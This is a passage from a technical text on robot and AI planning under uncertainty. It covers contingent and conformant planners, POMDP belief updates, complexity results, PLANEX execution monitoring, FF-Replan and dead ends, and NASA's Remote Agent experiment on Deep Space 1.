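A planner also has to represent how actions produce knowledge. This is easy for LOOK, which reveals the required fact directly, but many tests rely on inference. A person using litmus paper sees its color and infers whether a solution is acidic. To do this, they must know how the color depends on acidity and that the test has just taken place. Someone who finds red litmus paper on a table sees the same color but learns nothing about the solution unless they know the paper's history.

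A STRIPS operator could list "the agent knows whether the solution is acid" as an effect. But the modeler would have to decide in advance which actions count as tests, and the planner couldn't discover that another action would provide the same information. Moore wanted a system that could derive such conclusions from general principles about knowledge and action. He designed one and worked through its deductions by hand, but had not implemented it when he wrote his thesis.

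### Planners that branch

David Warren's *WARPLAN* (1974) described a planner for ordinary sequences of actions. In 1976 he extended it to produce conditional plans. The extended program, WARPLAN-C, could handle actions with exactly two possible outcomes, and once a plan split, its branches never rejoined. According to Pryor and Collins's *Planning for Contingencies* (1996), researchers then more or less abandoned contingency planning until the early 1990s.

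In 1992 Mark Peot and David Smith introduced CNLP, a planner that labels the parts of a plan with the circumstances in which they matter. Facts in CNLP can be true, false or unknown. Tossing a coin makes its upper side unknown, and a separate observation action then has the possible outcomes heads, tails and edge. These outcomes are part of the observation action, so CNLP needs a different action if somebody has tipped the coin off its edge, leaving only heads or tails possible. Pryor and Collins think this confuses what causes uncertainty with what resolves it.

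The Cassandra planner represents uncertainty as part of the action that causes it. An uncertain effect has an "unknown" precondition, which stands for conditions that the planner can neither perceive nor influence. When a plan relies on one outcome, Cassandra copies the goal for every other outcome and plans for each copy separately. It also adds a decision step with rules for choosing a branch. The facts that these rules test become knowledge goals, which Cassandra plans for like any other subgoal.

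In the box example, the rules test whether BOX1 is in R2. The robot could find out with LOOK, but LOOK requires it to be in R2, so the planner puts GOTHRU first. If the light in R2 were off, the planner could add a step to turn it on. The planner therefore handles Moore's knowledge preconditions as part of ordinary planning.

The rules don't always have to identify the exact outcome. If the goal is for a coin to lie flat, one test for "flat" covers both heads and tails. But testing only for what a branch needs from the uncertain outcome can be a mistake. In another of Cassandra's examples, an agent kicks a locked door, which breaks either the lock or the agent's foot. If the lock breaks, the agent opens the door, and otherwise it picks the lock first. Picking the lock doesn't depend on the foot being broken, but it would fail if the lock were broken, so Cassandra adds a test to the second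 branch that the lock is intact.

C-BURIDAN, which Denise Draper, Steve Hanks and Daniel Weld introduced in 1994, added probabilities to contingent planning. It looks for a plan that is likely enough to succeed, so it can leave out branches for rare events. Cassandra has to cover every listed outcome that affects its goal, however unlikely, but it can work when nobody knows the probabilities. C-BURIDAN needs them before it starts and may produce a poor plan if they are wrong.

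Pryor and Collins acknowledge that Cassandra's plans repeat the same steps across branches. If the goal is to open a safe and spend the money on an evening out, Cassandra creates a branch for every possible combination of the safe and repeats the steps for the restaurant and the movies in each one. They also describe the program as too slow for practical use, and doubt that constructing a single plan for all circumstances is productive in the real world.

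Planners can reduce this duplication by reusing finished branches. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) describes a robot planner that keeps a list of belief states already connected to the goal. A new branch can stop once it reaches one of these states. In the box example, the branch for R3 could stop after pushing the box into R2, because the robot and the box are then in the same rooms as at the start of the other branch. The paper's planner assumes the robot can fully observe its contacts with objects, which limits the number of branches but requires reliable contact sensors.

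### Plans that work without looking

Sometimes sensing is impossible or not worthwhile. In such cases, the agent can use a conformant plan, which contains no observations and reaches the goal from every state the agent considers possible. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) gives the example of a medical instrument that may or may not be sterile. The instrument may be hard to test but easy to sterilize, and sterilizing it ensures that it is sterile in either case.

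The standard test problem is the "bomb in the toilet", which Pryor and Collins credit to Moore. One of two identical packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms it. The agent can't tell the packages apart, but it can dunk both:

| | If the bomb is in package 1 | If the bomb is in package 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Armed | Armed |
| After dunking package 1 | Disarmed | Armed |
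| After dunking package 2 | Disarmed | Disarmed |

Now suppose that dunking a package clogs the toilet, and that the agent can't dunk anything in a clogged toilet. If it dunks package 1 first, it can't dunk package 2, and vice versa. Dunking is the only action in this version, so no conformant plan exists, although one dunk would be enough if the agent knew which package held the bomb.

The planner can't solve each possible world separately and then combine the solutions, because an agent that can't observe which world it is in can't restrict an action to one of them. In the clogging problem, dunking package 1 disarms the bomb in one world but blocks the necessary dunk in the other. Smith and Weld's program, Conformant Graphplan, builds a separate graph of possible actions for each world, but when it selects an action for one world, it also checks what that action would do in the others.

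An additional action could make the clogged version solvable. If the agent can X-ray the packages, it can follow a contingent plan and dunk only the one with the bomb. If the agent can instead unclog the toilet, the conformant plan is to dunk one package, unclog the toilet and dunk the other.

The box problem also has a conformant plan if we assume, as Nguyen and colleagues did for incomplete models, that a failed action changes nothing:

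| Action | Possible states afterward (robot's room, box's room) |
|---|---|
| Start | (R1, R2) or (R1, R3) |
| GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) | (R2, R2) or (R2, R3) |
| GOTHRU(D2, R2, R3) | (R3, R2) or (R3, R3) |
| PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D2, R3, R2) | (R3, R2) or (R2, R2) |
| GOTHRU(D2, R3, R2) | (R2, R2) |
| PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) | (R1, R1) |

If the box starts in R2, the first push fails and the robot then walks back to R2. If it starts in R3, the push succeeds and the walk back fails because the robot is already in R2. Either way, the robot and the box end up in R2, which removes the uncertainty without any sensing. This plan works only if failed actions are harmless, and it always takes five actions, whereas the contingent plan takes two or four plus a look.

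### Actions with several outcomes

The outcome of an action may be uncertain, as well as the location of the box. Suppose the box is in R2 and the robot can always see where everything is, but a push through D1 sometimes slips and leaves both the robot and the box in R2. The result of the push is then a set of possible states, {(R1, R1), (R2, R2)}.

Alessandro Cimatti and colleagues distinguished two guarantees for such problems. A strong plan reaches the goal within a bounded number of steps, whatever the outcomes of its actions. A strong cyclic plan may repeat actions without a fixed limit, as long as the goal remains reachable from every state the plan can lead to.

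A planner can look for a strong plan by starting with the set of goal states and working backwards, repeatedly adding any state in which some action leads *only* to states already in the set. If every push through D1 can slip, the state (R2, R2) never enters the set, because the push can leave the box and the robot in (R2, R2), so no strong plan exists. But "push, check, and push again if the box is still in R2" is a strong cyclic plan, because each new push could succeed.

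*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) defines a solution this way and explains that retrying works on the assumption that every possible outcome has a nonzero probability each time. If each push has an 80 percent chance of success, independent of earlier attempts, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million. A lower success rate would require more attempts, but the chance of failing forever would still be zero.

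This assumption, often called fairness, is false for the worn latch in the earlier example, which either always holds or never does. If a modeler represents the latch as an action with two random outcomes, the planner will find a strong cyclic plan that may keep the robot trying the door forever.

Retrying also works only if the goal is still reachable after a failed attempt. If a slip could wedge the box permanently in the doorway, that state would be a dead end, so no strong cyclic plan could include that push.

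### Probabilities over possible states

A set of possible states does not show which states are more likely. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, replaces the set with a probability distribution, called a belief. It also specifies the probability of each result of an action, the probability of each observation in each state, and the rewards or penalties the agent receives. The task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions from beliefs, that gives the best expected total of rewards and penalties.

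After action a and observation o, the agent updates its belief b as follows:

> b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

T is the probability that the action leads from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of the observation in s′. The sum is the predicted probability of s′ after the action, and multiplying by O accounts for the observation. Dividing by the total probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

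Suppose the robot has entered R2 and believes that the box is there with probability 0.7 and in R3 with probability 0.3. If the box is in R2, its camera misses it 10 percent of the time. If the box isn't there, the camera correctly reports no box 95 percent of the time. Looking doesn't move anything, so the prediction is the same as the old belief. If the camera reports no box, the update is:

```
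Box in R2:  0.10 × 0.7 = 0.070     0.070 / 0.355 = 0.197
Box in R3:  0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285     0.285 / 0.355 = 0.803
```

The robot now assigns R3 a higher probability, but it still gives R2 almost 20 percent. The set-based contingent plan would have ruled out R2 after one look.

The robot can also use these probabilities to decide whether to look again. Suppose going to the wrong room wastes ten minutes and another look takes one minute. Going to R3 immediately has an expected loss of 1.97 minutes. If the robot looks again and follows the second report, the chance of choosing the wrong room falls to about 6 percent. The expected loss is then about 1.6 minutes, including the minute spent looking, so the second look is worthwhile. If the second report is also "no box", the probability that the box is in R2 falls to 2.5 percent, and a third look would take more time than it could save.

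This calculation assumes that the camera's errors are independent. If a shadow hid the box the first time, it will probably hide it again, and the robot will become too confident. Taking the second look from a different spot may provide better evidence.

The robot in *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026) can move its camera to a new viewpoint, remove a cover, grasp an object or defer. Its planner looks up to three information-gathering actions ahead. It assigns a penalty of 0.004 to moving the camera to the right and 0.160 to removing a cover, so removing a cover has to provide much more useful information to be worth choosing. The planner uses its predicted beliefs only to rank these actions, and after acting the robot plans again from new camera measurements.

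The same method can also apply when software reports an unclear result. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes a planner that groups all states that would produce the same observation into one branch and assigns the branch their total probability. The planner first maximizes the chance of verifiably completing the task, then the expected progress on the approved requirements, and only then considers the cost of recovery.

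### What it costs to cover every case

If a plan contains 20 observations in a row, each with two possible results, it can have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, branches. With 40 observations, it can have more than a trillion.

A plan often needs fewer branches than there are combinations of unknowns. Pryor and Collins describe a task in which a package is in one of two places and one of two cars is available. This seems to require four branches, but three are enough if one of the places is within walking distance, because the choice of car doesn't matter there. Merging branches can reduce the number much further. Suppose a robot has to go through 20 doors, any of which may be locked, and it can unlock them all. A planner that never merges branches has to plan separately for every combination of locked and unlocked doors. If it merges them after each door, it needs only 20 tests, each followed by an unlocking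 step where necessary. This works as long as the robot's situation after a door doesn't depend on whether the door was locked. If the robot's battery is low and unlocking uses power, the planner may have to keep the branches separate.

Complexity theory measures how hard it can be to determine whether a plan exists. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory bounded by a polynomial in the length of the problem description. EXPTIME contains the problems it can solve in exponential time, and EXPSPACE contains those it can solve with exponential memory. 2-EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

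Tom Bylander determined the complexity of classical planning, and Michael Littman that of planning with uncertain outcomes and full observability. Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, proved the result for conformant planning. Rintanen completed the series with partially observed planning:

| Planning problem | Complete for | Result |
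|---|---|---|
| Classical | PSPACE | Bylander, 1994 |
| Nondeterministic, fully observed | EXPTIME | Littman, 1997 |
| Conformant | EXPSPACE | Haslum and Jonsson |
| Nondeterministic, partially observed | 2-EXPTIME | Rintanen |

Rintanen attributes the increases to two causes. When the agent can't observe the whole state, the planner has to search over sets of states. A model with n true-or-false facts can have 2ⁿ states, and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states. Five facts give 32 states and more than four billion sets. When actions have several outcomes that the agent can observe, the plan also needs branches, and every branch has to succeed. Partially observed planning has both difficulties.

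Haslum and Jonsson use the number of possible belief states to bound the length of the shortest conformant plan. If a plan returns to an earlier belief state, the planner can remove the steps in between. The shortest plan therefore has at most 2^(2ⁿ) steps, although this bound is too large to be useful in practice.

The difficulty of conformant planning also depends on the form of the operators. Haslum and Jonsson show that it is only PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, if all the uncertainty is about the initial state and each action always has the same effects. Rintanen proves that it is still EXPSPACE-hard with deterministic actions if their effects can depend on the situation. For example, moving a box also moves a cup only if the cup is on the box. Adding realistic side effects like this to a model can make planning much harder.

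Rintanen cites a proof by Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon that no algorithm can always determine whether there is a plan that reaches its goal with at least a given probability, such as 90 percent, without making observations. A longer plan may always improve the chances, so the search has no general stopping point. If the length of the plan is limited, an algorithm can always determine the answer.

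These results describe the hardest problems in each class, so a planner may still solve a particular problem quickly. Designers also simplify their problems. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) represents uncertainty with a finite set of explicit hypotheses, and suggests covering only some of the contingencies to handle larger problems. The robot would then depend on frequent replanning, though this often takes less computation than preparing every branch in advance.

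### Contingencies that nobody listed

All these methods depend on someone listing the possibilities correctly. Pryor and Collins state that Cassandra's plans may fail if the model omits a source of uncertainty or one of its outcomes. Suppose a colleague has moved BOX1 to a corridor that isn't in the model. The robot looks in R2, doesn't find the box and concludes that it is in R3. The belief state now contains only that state, so the planner treats the false conclusion as certain. The robot goes to R3 and tries to push a box that isn't there.

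Using probabilities doesn't solve this problem. If the corridor is in the model but has an initial probability of zero, the update multiplies that zero by the probability of each observation, so no amount of evidence can raise it. If the corridor isn't in the model at all, the robot can only redistribute its belief between R2 and R3. Even if repeated failures to find the box make both explanations implausible, the update still forces their probabilities to add up to 1.

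A modeler can include the possibility that the object is somewhere else. *Selective Commitment* does this with hypotheses that the target is unobserved or absent, and the robot can defer instead of grasping something. This would keep the box-fetching robot from becoming certain about R3 just because R2 is empty. But the corridor would still be missing from the planner's model, so the robot couldn't plan a search there.

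A contingent planner can still miss many possibilities. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* identifies four of its assumptions that are false on the Moon. Contingent planning assumes that the description of possible initial states is correct, but records go out of date. It assumes that physical actions have predictable results, but a rover's attempts to grasp or reset equipment can fail. It treats sensing as instantaneous, but requests to Earth take time and may miss the communication window. It also assumes there are no dead ends, but a rover can't repair a damaged connector.

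Modelers can add branches for failed grasps and delays, but this requires the extra computation described above. Events outside the agent's control are harder to include because they can happen between any two steps. Cassandra doesn't handle them at all. Pryor and Collins contrast it with reactive systems such as universal plans, which specify a response to every situation expressible in the system's vocabulary, even if nobody can predict how it would arise. Such a system could respond if the box moved from R2 to R3 during the task, but it would need a wider vocabulary to find the box in the corridor.

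## Monitoring execution and replanning

A robot that can notice surprises and respond to them doesn't have to foresee them all. Execution monitoring means comparing the world with what the plan needs or predicts while the robot carries the plan out. A contingent plan also uses observations, but the planner has to prepare a response to each one in advance. With monitoring, the robot follows a simple plan until it no longer fits the situation, then calls the planner again.

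### Triangle tables and kernels

PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey's plans, had to work out before each action how much of the plan was still necessary and whether the robot could carry out that part in the current state. To make this quick to check, Fikes and colleagues stored each plan in a triangle table. For the box-fetching plan, the table looks like this:

| | From the initial model | Added by GOTHRU | Added by PUSHTHRU |
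|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) | \*Robot in R1; \*D1 joins R1 and R2 | | |
| Row 2: PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) | \*BOX1 in R2; \*D1 joins R1 and R2; \*doors work both ways | \*Robot in R2 | |
| Row 3: the goal | \*BOX1 is a box | | Robot in R1; \*BOX1 in R1 |

Each operator has a column whose top cell holds the operator's add list. The cells below hold the statements from that list that later operators have not yet deleted. For example, GOTHRU adds "robot in R2", but the push deletes it, so the cell below is empty. The asterisks mark the statements that STRIPS used to prove that an operator's precondition or the goal would hold. "Robot in R1" has no asterisk in row 3 because the goal doesn't mention the robot.

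The kernel of a row consists of the marked statements in the rectangle that stretches from that row down to the bottom left cell. The plan has three kernels:

```
Kernel 3 (stop):              BOX1 is a box, BOX1 in R1
Kernel 2 (push):              BOX1 is a box, BOX1 in R2, robot in R2,
                              D1 joins R1 and R2, doors work both ways
Kernel 1 (go, then push):     BOX1 is a box, BOX1 in R2, robot in R1,
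                              D1 joins R1 and R2, doors work both ways
```

If every statement in a kernel is true and the operators are correct, the plan from that row onward will reach the goal. Everything the remaining steps need is either in the kernel or on the add list of an earlier remaining step. A kernel therefore covers more than the next action's precondition. GOTHRU doesn't require the box to be in R2, but kernel 1 does, so a robot that learns the box is gone doesn't have to set off to fetch it.

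### Scanning from the goal backwards

Before each action, PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal. It stops at the first true kernel and runs the action in that row. If the goal kernel is true, the task is finished, and if no kernel is true, PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan. When nothing goes wrong, PLANEX runs the actions in their original order.

Suppose that the robot has gone through D1 and a colleague has meanwhile carried BOX1 to R1. Kernel 3 is true, so PLANEX stops and leaves out the push. The table below compares this with a push that fails and with a colleague who carries the box to R3 instead:

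| What happened | Robot | BOX1 | Kernel 3 | Kernel 2 | Kernel 1 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague brought the box to R1 | R2 | R1 | True | | | Stop |
| The push failed and nothing moved | R2 | R2 | False | True | | Push again |
| The robot lost the box on the way | R1 | R2 | False | False | True | Go back and push |
| A colleague took the box to R3 | R2 | R3 | False | False | False | Call STRIPS |

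In the last case STRIPS needs three actions: go to R3, push the box into R2 and push it into R1. After the first two, the robot and the box are both in R2, which makes kernel 2 of the old plan true again. Fikes and colleagues observe that replanning typically needs only a short sequence like this to return to the original plan. STRIPS can then reuse the rest of that plan, because it has stored it as a ready-made operator.

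Before storing a plan, STRIPS also generalizes it by replacing particular rooms, doors and objects with variables wherever its proofs allow. For the box task, PLANEX fixes only BOX1 and the destination R1. It can choose the doors and the other rooms again at each scan, so if the robot finds a door locked, PLANEX may be able to repeat part of the plan through another room. The original goal was to have *some* box in R1, but the version that PLANEX runs specifies BOX1, so the robot would still fetch BOX1 if someone put a different box in R1. Fikes and colleagues knew how to make the table more general but chose to avoid the extra complication.

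They also considered making a new plan after every action. They acknowledged that this would remove many of the problems of execution, but rejected it as "too costly". In their experiments, STRIPS took more than 12 minutes to find a seven-step plan. By contrast, a scan only looks for proofs of statements already in the table, and one failed proof can rule out several kernels. The bottom left cell belongs to all three kernels of the box plan, so if BOX1 turned out not to be a box, PLANEX could reject all three with one test.

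### Errors that the stored model hides

PLANEX tests a kernel by trying to prove it from the stored model, so its responses in the table depend on the model being up to date. If the push fails but the system records the predicted effects without checking them with a sensor, the model will place BOX1 in R1. PLANEX can then prove kernel 3 and reports the task as finished while the box is still in R2. If a colleague has brought the box but nobody reports it, the robot goes on to push a box that isn't there.

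Shakey was prone to such errors because it took pictures to fill known gaps in its model, and a false statement in the model doesn't create a gap.

Correct information about the current state does not repair a faulty operator either. In the box example, GOTHRU has no condition about locks. If D1 is locked, the robot stays in R1, where kernel 1 is still true, so PLANEX tries GOTHRU again. The scan checks only the current state, not how many times an action has failed, so PLANEX would keep trying as long as the door stayed locked. Calling STRIPS wouldn't help, because the same operators would produce the same plan. Fikes and colleagues' laboratory operators do require an open door, which is why their system could find another route.

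### How much monitoring can help

Monitoring is valuable even when each step is unlikely to fail. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each of which fails independently with probability 0.02. Without monitoring, one failure ruins the plan, so its chance of success is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent.

If the robot notices every failure and can try the step again, one retry per step raises its chance of completing the plan to 98 percent, and two retries raise it to 99.96 percent. The robot needs only 51 attempts on average to complete 50 steps.

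Now suppose that a quarter of the failures are irreversible, such as a cup that falls off the box and breaks when the user wanted it whole. Each attempt then has a 98 percent chance of success, a 1.5 percent chance of a failure that the robot can retry and a 0.5 percent chance of a dead end. Since the robot retries until one of the other two outcomes occurs, the chance of completing a step is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.005), or about 99.5 percent. Failures that the monitor misses have a similar effect:

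| Assumption | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 98% | 36% |
| The robot notices every failure and can retry | 100% | Almost 100% |
| The robot misses one failure in ten, and a missed failure ruins the plan | 99.8% | 90% |
| The robot notices every failure, but a quarter are irreversible | 99.5% | 78% |

More retries can't improve the last figure, so the designer has to make irreversible failures rarer or find a plan that avoids the risky steps. Longer tasks are also less likely to succeed. With 200 steps instead of 50 and the same share of irreversible failures, the chance of success falls back to 36 percent.

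Like the strong cyclic plans described earlier, this calculation assumes that each retry has a fresh chance of success, so it doesn't apply to the worn latch.

### Replanning with a classical planner

Faster planners made it practical to replan much more often than Shakey's designers could. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that uses a classical planner, FF, on problems whose actions have random outcomes. The program first converts the problem into a deterministic one, a step called determinization. It then runs FF to produce a plan and follows that plan until an action has an unexpected result, when it runs FF again from the new state.

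Yoon and colleagues compared two ways of determinizing a problem. Consider a push that moves the box with probability 0.8 and slips with probability 0.2:

```
Original action:        PUSH          moves the box (0.8) or slips (0.2)

Single outcome:         PUSH          moves the box

All outcomes:           PUSH-MOVES    moves the box
                        PUSH-SLIPS    leaves the box where it was
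```

The single-outcome method keeps only one result of each action, here the most likely. This can make a solvable problem look impossible. If a push worked only 40 percent of the time, the method would keep the slip and discard the success, and FF would find no way to move the box. The all-outcomes method turns each result into a separate action, so FF can plan as though it could choose the outcome. FF-Replan then performs the original push and observes the result.

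Neither method gives FF the probabilities, yet the single-outcome version of FF-Replan won the first international competition for probabilistic planners, in 2004. The organizers' server simulated the world, and each planner had up to 30 attempts at a problem within 15 minutes. Most of the other entries used methods designed for Markov decision processes, which represent the probabilities explicitly. FF-Replan did well on probabilistic versions of block-stacking and box-delivery problems, where failures caused delay but rarely left the planner far from its goal.

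FF-Replan did not officially enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on its problems. It had the highest success rate in five of the nine domains and never ranked below second. The researchers attribute much of this to FF's speed, which let the program handle problems too large for many of its competitors.

The method did badly in several 2004 problems with dead ends. In one of them, a block could explode and make the goal unreachable. All-outcomes FF-Replan still succeeded in a few attempts at this problem, while every planner that had entered the competition failed every attempt. In a 2006 domain in which a car could get a flat tire, it succeeded in more than 80 percent of attempts. On closer inspection, Yoon and colleagues found that many of these problems did not require a careful choice of route and that the program had succeeded by luck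 in others. The competition results were therefore good evidence that replanning is efficient, but not that it handles danger well.

### When the shortest route leads to a dead end

In response to the success of FF-Replan, Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux asked in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (2007) which problems really require a planner to consider probabilities. They called these problems "probabilistically interesting". According to a summary in the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), there must be more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which path it takes. There must also be a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing between two actions that both have some chance of leading to the goal.

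The smallest example in "Probabilistic Planning vs. Replanning" is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it takes fewer steps but carries a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. A single-outcome determinization keeps only the more likely result of climbing, a safe descent, and an all-outcomes determinization lets the planner choose that result. In both cases, the shortest plan is to climb. If the person falls, monitoring would detect it, but replanning could not help because the fall is fatal.

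The triangle tireworld presents the same choice on a larger scale. As *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2024) describes it, a car drives from one location to the next and may get a flat tire on the way. If a spare is available, the driver can change the tire, but otherwise the car is stuck and cannot reach the goal. Only some locations have spares, and the car can carry only one at a time.

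Take a small triangle in which every move has a 50 percent chance of causing a flat. The car starts without a spare, and a flat on arrival at the goal doesn't matter:

```
Direct route:  Start → A → Goal              no spare at A
Long route:    Start → B → C → D → Goal      spares at B, C and D
```

On the long route, the driver can repair every flat where it occurs, so the car always arrives. The direct route leaves the car stuck at A half the time. FF-Replan chooses the direct route because it takes two moves instead of four. If the tire goes flat on the way to A, the program detects the unexpected state and replans, but by then no plan can get the car to its destination.

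One possible repair is to give FF information about the probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* describes an all-outcomes version in which an outcome with probability p costs −log p, so the lowest-cost plan is the most probable sequence of outcomes. This works on the roof, where calling for help costs nothing and climbing costs −ln 0.6, or 0.51. It still fails in the triangle, where every outcome of every move has probability 0.5 and costs 0.69, so the direct route costs 1.39 and the long one 2.77. Because the method considers one sequence of outcomes at a time, and not what the driver could do after each outcome, it treats a flat that the driver can repair as no better than one that ends the trip.

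The difference grows quickly with the size of the triangle. If the direct route has no spares and the long route has one at every stop, the chances are:

| Moves on the direct route | Chance of arriving | Moves on the long route | Chance of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 100% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 8 | 100% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 12 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 20 | 100% |

These problems were designed to be unfavorable to replanning, and they don't show how common such choices are in practice. But they do show that a replanner can need probabilities no matter how fast it is. The planner needs the information about spares before the car leaves, and replanning more often would not provide it.

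### Planning to avoid dead ends

Later planners tried to keep the speed of replanning while considering failures in advance. Robust-FF, which won the 2008 competition, also starts with a plan for a determinized problem. It then looks for likely outcomes that the plan doesn't cover and plans for those too, until the chance of meeting an unplanned state is small. Schmalz notes in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that current replanners still can't guarantee that their solutions are optimal or will reach the goal. He proposes CoGNeRe, a replanner that uses methods from operations research to provide such guarantees.

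Sometimes every route carries some risk. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, study how to find the highest possible probability of reaching the goal and a policy that achieves it. Without the spare at C, the long route in the small triangle is no longer safe. Half the time, the car reaches B without a flat and can carry B's spare to C. When it gets a flat on the way to B, it has to use that spare there, and it then has a 50 percent chance of getting stuck at C. The long route therefore succeeds 75 percent of the time, still better than 50 percent for the direct route.

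Maximizing this probability can produce plans with very high costs, because a tiny reduction in risk justifies any amount of extra driving. The planner in *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* instead minimizes expected cost and assigns a penalty to dead ends, set at 500 in most of the test domains. With that penalty, a 1 percent risk of getting stuck is worth taking if it saves more than 5 units of cost. People have to choose the penalty, and the right figure depends on what a dead end means in practice, so 500 may be right for a stranded car but is wrong for a climber's death.

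The same planner also tries to recognize dead ends early by solving a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false. If the goal is unreachable even in that problem, the state is a dead end, and the planner doesn't have to explore what follows it. But the test can miss dead ends. For example, if a robot has one battery and two tasks that each use it up, the simplified problem lets the robot use the battery twice.

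A designer can also combine these approaches by preparing branches for the most dangerous outcomes and leaving the rest to replanning. But if the model doesn't include flat tires, every planner in this section will choose the direct route.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA tested monitoring and replanning on the spacecraft Deep Space 1. The software, called the Remote Agent, combined a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*). Operators normally send a spacecraft detailed sequences of timed commands, but they could give the Remote Agent goals instead, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine for a certain share of the week.

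The Remote Agent's planner dropped several classical assumptions. Its activities had durations and could overlap. Its model included limits on shared resources, such as electrical power, and rules such as "do not take images while thrusting". It also scheduled conditions that had to hold for a period, such as keeping the camera pointed at an asteroid while taking pictures. Making a plan on board took 50 to 90 minutes, so the Remote Agent couldn't run the planner after every small problem.

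The executive turned the plan's activities into commands and tried to maintain the conditions the plan required. If the camera had to stay on for an hour but switched off after ten minutes, the executive would try to turn it on again. Plans allowed extra time for such repairs, so a short delay did not invalidate the rest of the plan.

The diagnosis program, Livingstone, inferred conditions that the sensors did not measure directly. When the executive sent a command to turn on the camera, Livingstone used its model to predict the readings of the switch and electrical current sensors. If the actual readings differed, it looked for the most likely combination of component failures that would explain them. It then searched the same model for the least demanding recovery, such as resetting a device or switching to a backup. Livingstone could use conflicting evidence to revise its estimate of the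 spacecraft's state, while PLANEX could only test whether its stored statements supported the next step.

The Remote Agent responded to faults at two levels. The executive and Livingstone first tried to repair the problem within the current plan. If they had no repairs left, the executive discarded the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby mode and called the planner to generate a new plan that accounted for the failure. The spacecraft could wait an hour for a plan because it was cruising and its standby mode was safe.

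The experiment began on May 17. The planner made its first plan, but it searched through more alternatives than it had on the ground because a file on the spacecraft contained a different set of asteroids. The Remote Agent then replanned after a simulated failure of the camera's power switch. Around seven o'clock the next morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent hadn't turned off the engine when expected. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although other parts of the software were still working. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the team gathered information about the fault before ending the test. By then the experiment had met an estimated 70 percent of its objectives.

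The fault was a deadlock between two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), each waiting for a signal from the other. This can happen when a thread checks for a signal, finds none and prepares to wait. If the signal arrives between the check and the wait, the thread misses it and may wait forever. Programmers prevent this with a critical section, which stops other threads from interfering between the two steps, but the executive's code was missing one that it needed.

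The same race between the threads had occurred thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. If 3,000 races run without a deadlock, we can be fairly confident that the chance of one in any single race is below about one in a thousand. But that applies only if the timing in flight matches the tests. Even then, a program that runs for days on a spacecraft may have many more chances to fail.

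Bernard and colleagues explain that they chose their formal tests to exercise the models of the spacecraft, and only incidentally tested the general-purpose programs that used those models. They considered this reasonable for code that had been stable for years, but the executive also contained newer code, and concurrency errors can stay hidden for a long time.

The planner's test cases also assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour. In the last months before the flight, the team found many situations in which the planner couldn't produce a plan in time. The two-day experiment might need a new plan at any of 172,800 seconds, which was too many to test, so the team identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at and around them. The team estimated that the planner would still fail at about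 0.5 percent of possible start times, and prepared procedures for such a failure.

Another group at NASA had used a different method, model checking, to find concurrency errors. A model checker systematically explores the possible orders in which threads can take their steps. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that early in the project the checker found five errors that the developers acknowledged testing would not have found. One was the same kind of error as the one that later caused the deadlock, but in a different part of the software. The researchers had to translate the code into a simplified model by hand, which took considerable effort, and the checker could find only errors that the model preserved.

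The Remote Agent team quickly wrote a correction and designed a new six-hour test overnight for the remaining objectives. The managers of Deep Space 1 approved the test but did not install the correction, because nobody had tested it enough. They judged that the deadlock was unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

During this second test, on May 21, a message with a sensor value never reached the Remote Agent, so the software's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the real one. Resending the values at regular intervals would have solved the problem. The team had known about this weakness but decided that fixing it was beyond the scope of the experiment. The error happened to be harmless, and the Remote Agent completed the test.

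The two tests together met all the objectives, which were to demonstrate particular abilities, such as planning on board, rejecting low-priority goals that the software could not achieve and replanning after a failure. The software controlled only some of the spacecraft's systems, and the test scenarios used simulated faults that the team had chosen beforehand. The Remote Agent recovered from those faults, but people on the ground had to deal with the deadlock.

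## Acting on current perception instead of a stored plan

Many of the failures described so far begin with a stored description that no longer matches the world, or never did. In the mid-1980s several researchers concluded that robots should stop relying on such descriptions. A robot that looks at a doorway when it gets there doesn't need a stored record of whether the doorway is clear, so nobody has to keep one up to date.

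### Brooks's layers

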